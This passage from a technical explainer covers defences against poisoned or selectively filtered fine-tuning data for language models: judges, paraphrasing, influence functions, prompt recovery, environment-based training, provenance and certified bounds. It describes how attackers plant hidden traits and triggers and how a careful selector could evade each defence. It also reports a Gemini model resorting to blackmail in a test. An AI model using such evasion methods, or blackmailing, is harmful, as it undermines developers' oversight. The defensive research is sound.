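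| Student and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
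| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Students trained on clean answers almost never named the target. Paraphrasing cut Reagan's share in the smaller model from 78% to 24%, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the reductions marginal. But the effect wasn't reliable, and 24% would still be too high for any developer.

The informed judge removed at most 5.8% of the examples for any target. Some of its choices were sensible, such as removing a list of things people forget for a party because the list included "bin liners", which Americans call trash bags. It removed so few examples partly because the researchers had already used the same model to screen the data while preparing it. An attacker can do that too, so the test is fair, but it is weaker evidence of how a different judge would do.

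They tried eleven defences. For one, they trained a classifier on held-out poisoned examples for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Discarding everything it didn't class as clean reduced the rate for Stalin to 0% in GPT-4.1 mini but left the other targets between 34% and 56%. The informed judge did catch every poisoned example in the dataset that produced the Hitler persona, so the filters could detect attacks with recognisable content.

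In Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, every answer came from the biased teacher. When they mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For triggers, Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number mattered instead. The difference makes sense, because clean text constantly contradicts a general preference but never contradicts a rare trigger. A developer who mixes data from many suppliers is therefore better protected against this attack than one who buys from a single supplier. Open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, gave the teacher more room to express its preference and produced a much stronger effect.

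### Why deleting examples may not remove a trait

Developers can run into the same difficulty without an attacker, because they often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train new models on answers written by older ones. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three unwanted traits in Gemini. The model doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and showed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. Removing the examples that displayed a trait worked surprisingly badly.

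To find out where the traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't have them. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts with answers from different teachers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. When they came from Olmo's own training data, it mostly did neither. The prompts were identical, so these two traits must have come from the answers.

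They then changed only the 734 of 10,000 cases in which one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the student's doubts about the date, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail when they changed the 540 cases that involved role-play.

The refund example suggests why. If a company deletes the rude replies to Michael's refund requests, the model has no examples for that case and falls back on what it learned from the remaining data. Replacing the rude replies with polite ones gives it examples to follow. Google DeepMind leaves the mechanism open. The student may infer a whole character from the remaining answers, or milder examples of the trait may get past the filter. The third trait, distress, differed in that it declined when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the teacher.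 These are informal, preliminary results on one family of models, but Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* gives a way to reproduce such transfers with openly available models.

Replacement requires a teacher without the trait, and that teacher may have traits of its own. Testing one part of the data separately can also mislead, because examples that do nothing alone can create a backdoor in a mixture (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*).

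### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

If nobody can recognise the harmful examples by reading them, a developer can try to calculate which ones matter. An influence function estimates how the loss on some answer t would change if an example z had counted slightly more in training:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient, which lists how the loss on that text changes with each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If H is ignored, the formula shows whether a training step on z would also have made t more likely. H is too big to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so every practical method approximates it.

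In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples that such methods pick out were relevant to the behaviour. On average they were, but the kind of example and the share of relevant ones varied with the phenomenon, the model size and the method. The methods are therefore reliable enough for exploring a dataset but not for certifying one.

Google DeepMind raises a further problem, this one of principle. These methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. If any large subset of the data would produce the trait, removing a few examples changes nothing, so every example gets a low score even though together they are responsible.

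*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) addresses this problem using the Phantom Transfer data. Its method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without being told what to look for. This is an advance on the judges, which failed even when they were told what the trait was. The test data are convenient, though, because each poisoned dataset has a clean counterpart, which somebody who downloads a suspicious dataset rarely has.

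### Recovering the prompt behind a dataset

A dataset can also be judged as a whole. At Stanford, Hu and colleagues had proved that a teacher's own system prompt fits its number lists better than any other prompt does. They turned this into a detector called SALVE, which looks for the prompt that best explains a dataset:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model, whose parameters stay fixed, predicts the dataset as well as possible. The result works like a prompt but isn't made of words.
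2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words.
3. Since the first attempt is often useless, it builds the wording one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds it tries 64 continuations and keeps the four that best predict a sample of the data.

The method named the right animal in 18 of 20 prompts recovered from number lists by teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also asks the model to put the vectors into words did so in 17. Seven other methods, which search for the text in different ways, never named the right animal, though some found gibberish strings that fitted the data fairly well.

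The prompts SALVE recovered reduced the loss by about three quarters as much as the teacher's real prompt did. The average loss on held-out lists was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the real one.

SALVE also worked on preference pairs from logit-linear selection, where there is no hidden author and every text is genuine. For almost all of the five models Hu and colleagues tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could guess the planted trait. One such prompt began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." Randomly chosen pairs gave bland prompts that almost never led to such a guess. This is the section's most promising result for strategically selected data, because the method doesn't need any single example to look suspicious.

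The recovered prompt can include invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt that was supposed to describe flattery. Hu and colleagues also tested datasets that they knew contained a hidden trait. A single prompt may describe only the strongest effect, so an attacker could try to hide a weak preference behind an obvious purpose, such as the demand for brevity in Phantom Transfer.

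Developers can also look for traces in the trained model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using only the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference back into the activity makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Questioning the model can also work. When Draganov and colleagues asked a model with a planted love of Reagan questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge found something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Questioning was much less effective on a model that favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan, because an auditor would have to guess the trigger.

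### Testing a suspected shortcut

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly by editing the text. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates both the search for shortcuts and the test. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it correlates with a label in two separate parts of the data.

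Before editing any text, the program looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label too often. It runs the editing test only on patterns for which the classifier does this. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on preference data for training reward models and found readable correlations there.

A careful selector could evade this defence. The second step needs examples in which the pattern and the label disagree, and the fully filtered restaurant reviews contain none. A developer would have to write some or get them from another source. Short code must also be able to detect the pattern, which rules out a faint preference spread over thousands of word choices.

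### Training across environments

A developer can collect data under several conditions and favour the correlations that stay the same across them, instead of searching for bad ones. Researchers call each condition an environment, which for text might be a website, a country or a year.

Suppose a model has to choose between two ways of classifying reviews. The mention of ambience matches the verdict in 95% of reviews on website A and 75% on website B. The wording gives the right answer 80% of the time on both. If the model fits a single probability to the pooled data, its average losses are:

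| Feature | Website A | Website B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambience | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Wording | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Empirical risk minimisation prefers ambience because its average loss is lower. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the 2019 paper with the cows and camels, proposes a different objective. Write f for the log-odds that the model gives and R_e for its average loss in environment e. Training then minimises

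sum over environments of [R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²]

The slope shows whether the model would fit an environment better if it were more or less confident. A model that relies on ambience settles on log-odds of 1.7, but the best value is 2.9 for website A and 1.1 for website B. One slope is negative and the other positive, so they are squared to stop them from cancelling. A model that relies on the wording has log-odds of 1.4, which is the best value for both websites, so its penalty is zero. With a large enough λ, training favours the model that relies on the wording.

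Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the losses themselves. Its simpler version minimises

average of the R_e + β × variance of the R_e

With β = 10, a model that uses only ambience can't get this below about 0.55, however it adjusts its confidence, while a model that uses the wording gets 0.50. Another version allows negative weights, so that training covers environments more extreme than any in the data. For example, 1.5 times website B's loss minus 0.5 times website A's is 0.77, which equals the loss on an imaginary website where ambience matches the verdict in only 65% of reviews.

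The two methods can give different results. If website B has more lukewarm reviews, even a perfect reader will have a higher loss there. Risk extrapolation penalises this difference, but invariant risk minimisation doesn't.

Both methods need labels identifying each example's environment, and the false link has to vary between environments. Two environments, such as two websites, are rarely enough. In 2021 Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even for simple linear models, invariant risk minimisation can need more environments than there are spurious features. With fewer, it may return a model that still relies on some of those features.

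A selector who controls all the environments can make these methods favour the false link. Suppose they filter both websites until ambience matches the verdict in 90% of reviews on each, while the wording matches it in 85% on one and 75% on the other. Ambience is now the stable feature, so the penalty pushes the model towards it. Randomly mislabelling which website each review came from would have a similar effect, because every feature would then look equally stable. One honest source that the selector can't control would expose the false link, provided the developer knows which source that is.

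### When somebody sets the cue on purpose

A stable feature is one whose relationship to the outcome held in the environments available to the developer. An attacker will look for a change those environments don't include, so it helps to ask how well the model is guaranteed to perform in the worst case.

The model described earlier judges a share λ of reviews by the cue and reads the others with 90% accuracy. If an adversary can set the cue freely, they will make it wrong every time. The model's guaranteed accuracy is then (1 − λ) × 0.9, which is highest when λ = 0 and the model ignores the cue. But if the adversary can change the cue in only 5% of reviews, and the cue is right in all the others, a model that relies on the cue alone is guaranteed 95% accuracy, compared with 90% from reading. Whether a model should give up a useful correlation therefore depends on how much of the data an adversary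 can change.

The guarantee also assumes that the adversary can't change the features the model relies on instead, but anyone who can post a fake review can write "the food was wonderful" as easily as mention the ambience.

### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

If the developer knows which cue to worry about, they can group the data by cue and label, then keep the same number of examples from each group. Deleting half of the counterexamples from the 1,000 restaurant reviews left groups of 250, 250, 125 and 125. Keeping 125 from each leaves 500 reviews in which ambience and verdict are independent again. The developer loses a third of the remaining data but no longer has to know how the selector worked.

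Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, keeps all the data and changes the objective from the average loss to the worst group's:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of R_g

A model can't do well on this measure if it does badly on a small group. But neither method helps if the selector deleted every counterexample, because the groups that held them are empty. There is then nothing to balance, and the maximum covers only the two groups that the shortcut gets right.

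Both need group labels, so someone has to name the cue and mark it in every example. A selector can defeat this by choosing a cue that nobody has thought of, or by supplying false marks. Some methods avoid group labels by training a first model and giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong. This works for accidental shortcuts, because those examples tend to be the ones where the shortcut fails. It is risky with planted data, because the first model also gets deliberately mislabelled examples wrong, and giving them more weight strengthens the poisoning.

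Retraining the last layer takes much less computation. A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the intended feature too, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. In 2023 Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze the rest of the network and refitted only that layer on a small balanced dataset. UNMASK's patterns can supply the groups used to balance the dataset. Refitting with these groups raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, where shared words suggest the wrong answer. Ravuru and Srivastava also measured a toxicity classifier's accuracy on sixteen combinations of label and demographic group in a dataset of online comments. With UNMASK's groups, accuracy on the worst combination was 70.1%, the same as with groups labelled by hand.

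These are classifiers with a handful of labels, whereas a chatbot's last layer scores many thousands of tokens, and it isn't obvious what a balanced dataset would be for a chatbot. The method is also weak against backdoors. A balanced set without the trigger contains no evidence about how the model should respond to it. And if the earlier layers turn the trigger into the same internal signal as a real complaint, no choice of weights in the last layer can separate the two.

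### Edited examples and consistency

People can also write the missing examples. In 2020 Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change texts as little as possible so that the correct label reversed. In the fully filtered reviews, all 250 that mention ambience are positive. Adding a negative version of each, with the remark about ambience unchanged, means that half of the reviews mentioning ambience are positive again. Unlike reweighting and balancing, this works even when the selector has deleted every counterexample.

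The method requires an editor who knows which part of the text should determine the label. It can also introduce new shortcuts. Hurried editors may reverse a review by inserting "not", as the workers who built MNLI did when they wrote contradictions. If a language model does the editing, its edits may transmit its own traits, and the Phantom Transfer results give no reason to expect that readers would notice them.

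Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a prompt. It needs no correct labels, so it takes even less work to set up. If the analyst first decides which part of the text shouldn't matter, it resembles the invariance that Veitch and colleagues proposed. Without that decision, it can backfire. Africa and Mani found in June 2026 that consistency training can entrench a shortcut the model has already learned.

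Training a model to answer consistently across paraphrases can make it less accurate, and a developer could mistake the higher consistency for an improvement. Suppose a model labels a complaint positive in six out of ten paraphrases because they all mention the ambience. If training moves every answer towards the majority, the model will label all ten positive. Had it started at four out of ten, the same training would have removed the error. Agreement among answers is evidence of correctness only if the versions differ in whatever the model is wrongly relying on, and here that is the topic, which paraphrases normally preserve.

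### Provenance

All these methods are meant to repair data after it has arrived. Developers can also try to keep bad data out by checking its provenance, a record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. Provenance records should cover models as well as datasets. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

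The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a public dataset lists each page's hash next to its web address, an attacker who buys a lapsed address can't swap in a new page unnoticed. But legitimate pages also change, for example when a site updates its menu or an advertisement, and the developer loses those as well.

A fingerprint proves only that a text is the one somebody recorded, not that the text is true or that the person who recorded it had good intentions. For fine-tuning data, the record should at least include which model wrote each answer and under what system prompt, since both can affect a model trained on the answers in ways that the answers don't reveal. For selected data, it should include everything the selector rejected and the rule they used, so that a developer could correct for the selection instead of guessing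 the selector's aim. Few suppliers have a reason to provide this information, and a dishonest one would falsify it.

### Certified bounds

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no set of up to m bad examples can change a given answer. One method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. The division must depend only on each example's own text, so that adding one doesn't move the others. A bad example can then corrupt only one model. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the worst that m examples can do is move m votes from one to the other, so the answer is safe as long as

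2m < n₁ − n₂

If 501 models voted 400 to 101, no set of 149 bad examples could change the result. The guarantee holds whatever the examples contain, so it covers subliminal effects and triggers that nobody has thought of.

This defence is extremely demanding for a language model. To withstand 250 planted documents, the number in the gibberish experiment, it needs at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-parameter model among them leaves about 520 million tokens each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about a quarter the size of the original BERT. All 501 would have to run for every token of an answer, and models that small seldom all agree on anything difficult.

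Fine-tuning is a more realistic setting. A developer could divide 10,000 examples into 101 parts and fine-tune 101 copies of one pretrained model on about 99 examples each. In the best case, 50 bad examples wouldn't change the result of the vote. The guarantee wouldn't cover the pretrained model, and each copy would learn from very little data.

Differential privacy, a method designed to protect the people in a dataset, also limits how much each example can influence a model. In its basic form, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, and m examples can multiply it by at most e^(mε). To ensure that 250 examples can at most double the probability of a bad outcome, ε has to be about 0.003. Training reaches a small ε by clipping each example's contribution and adding random noise, which makes the model worse. Google trained VaultGemma,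 a model with a billion parameters, this way in 2025 and put its quality at about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Its ε is 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, so, ignoring a small additive term in the guarantee, five planted passages can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most about 22,000.

Both kinds of bound are meant for attacks that use a few bad examples. The selector in the restaurant example deleted up to 500 of 1,000 reviews, and the poisoned datasets in Phantom Transfer came entirely from the biased teacher. No useful bound can cover changes on that scale, because a model that hardly responds to half of its training data can't learn much from the other half.
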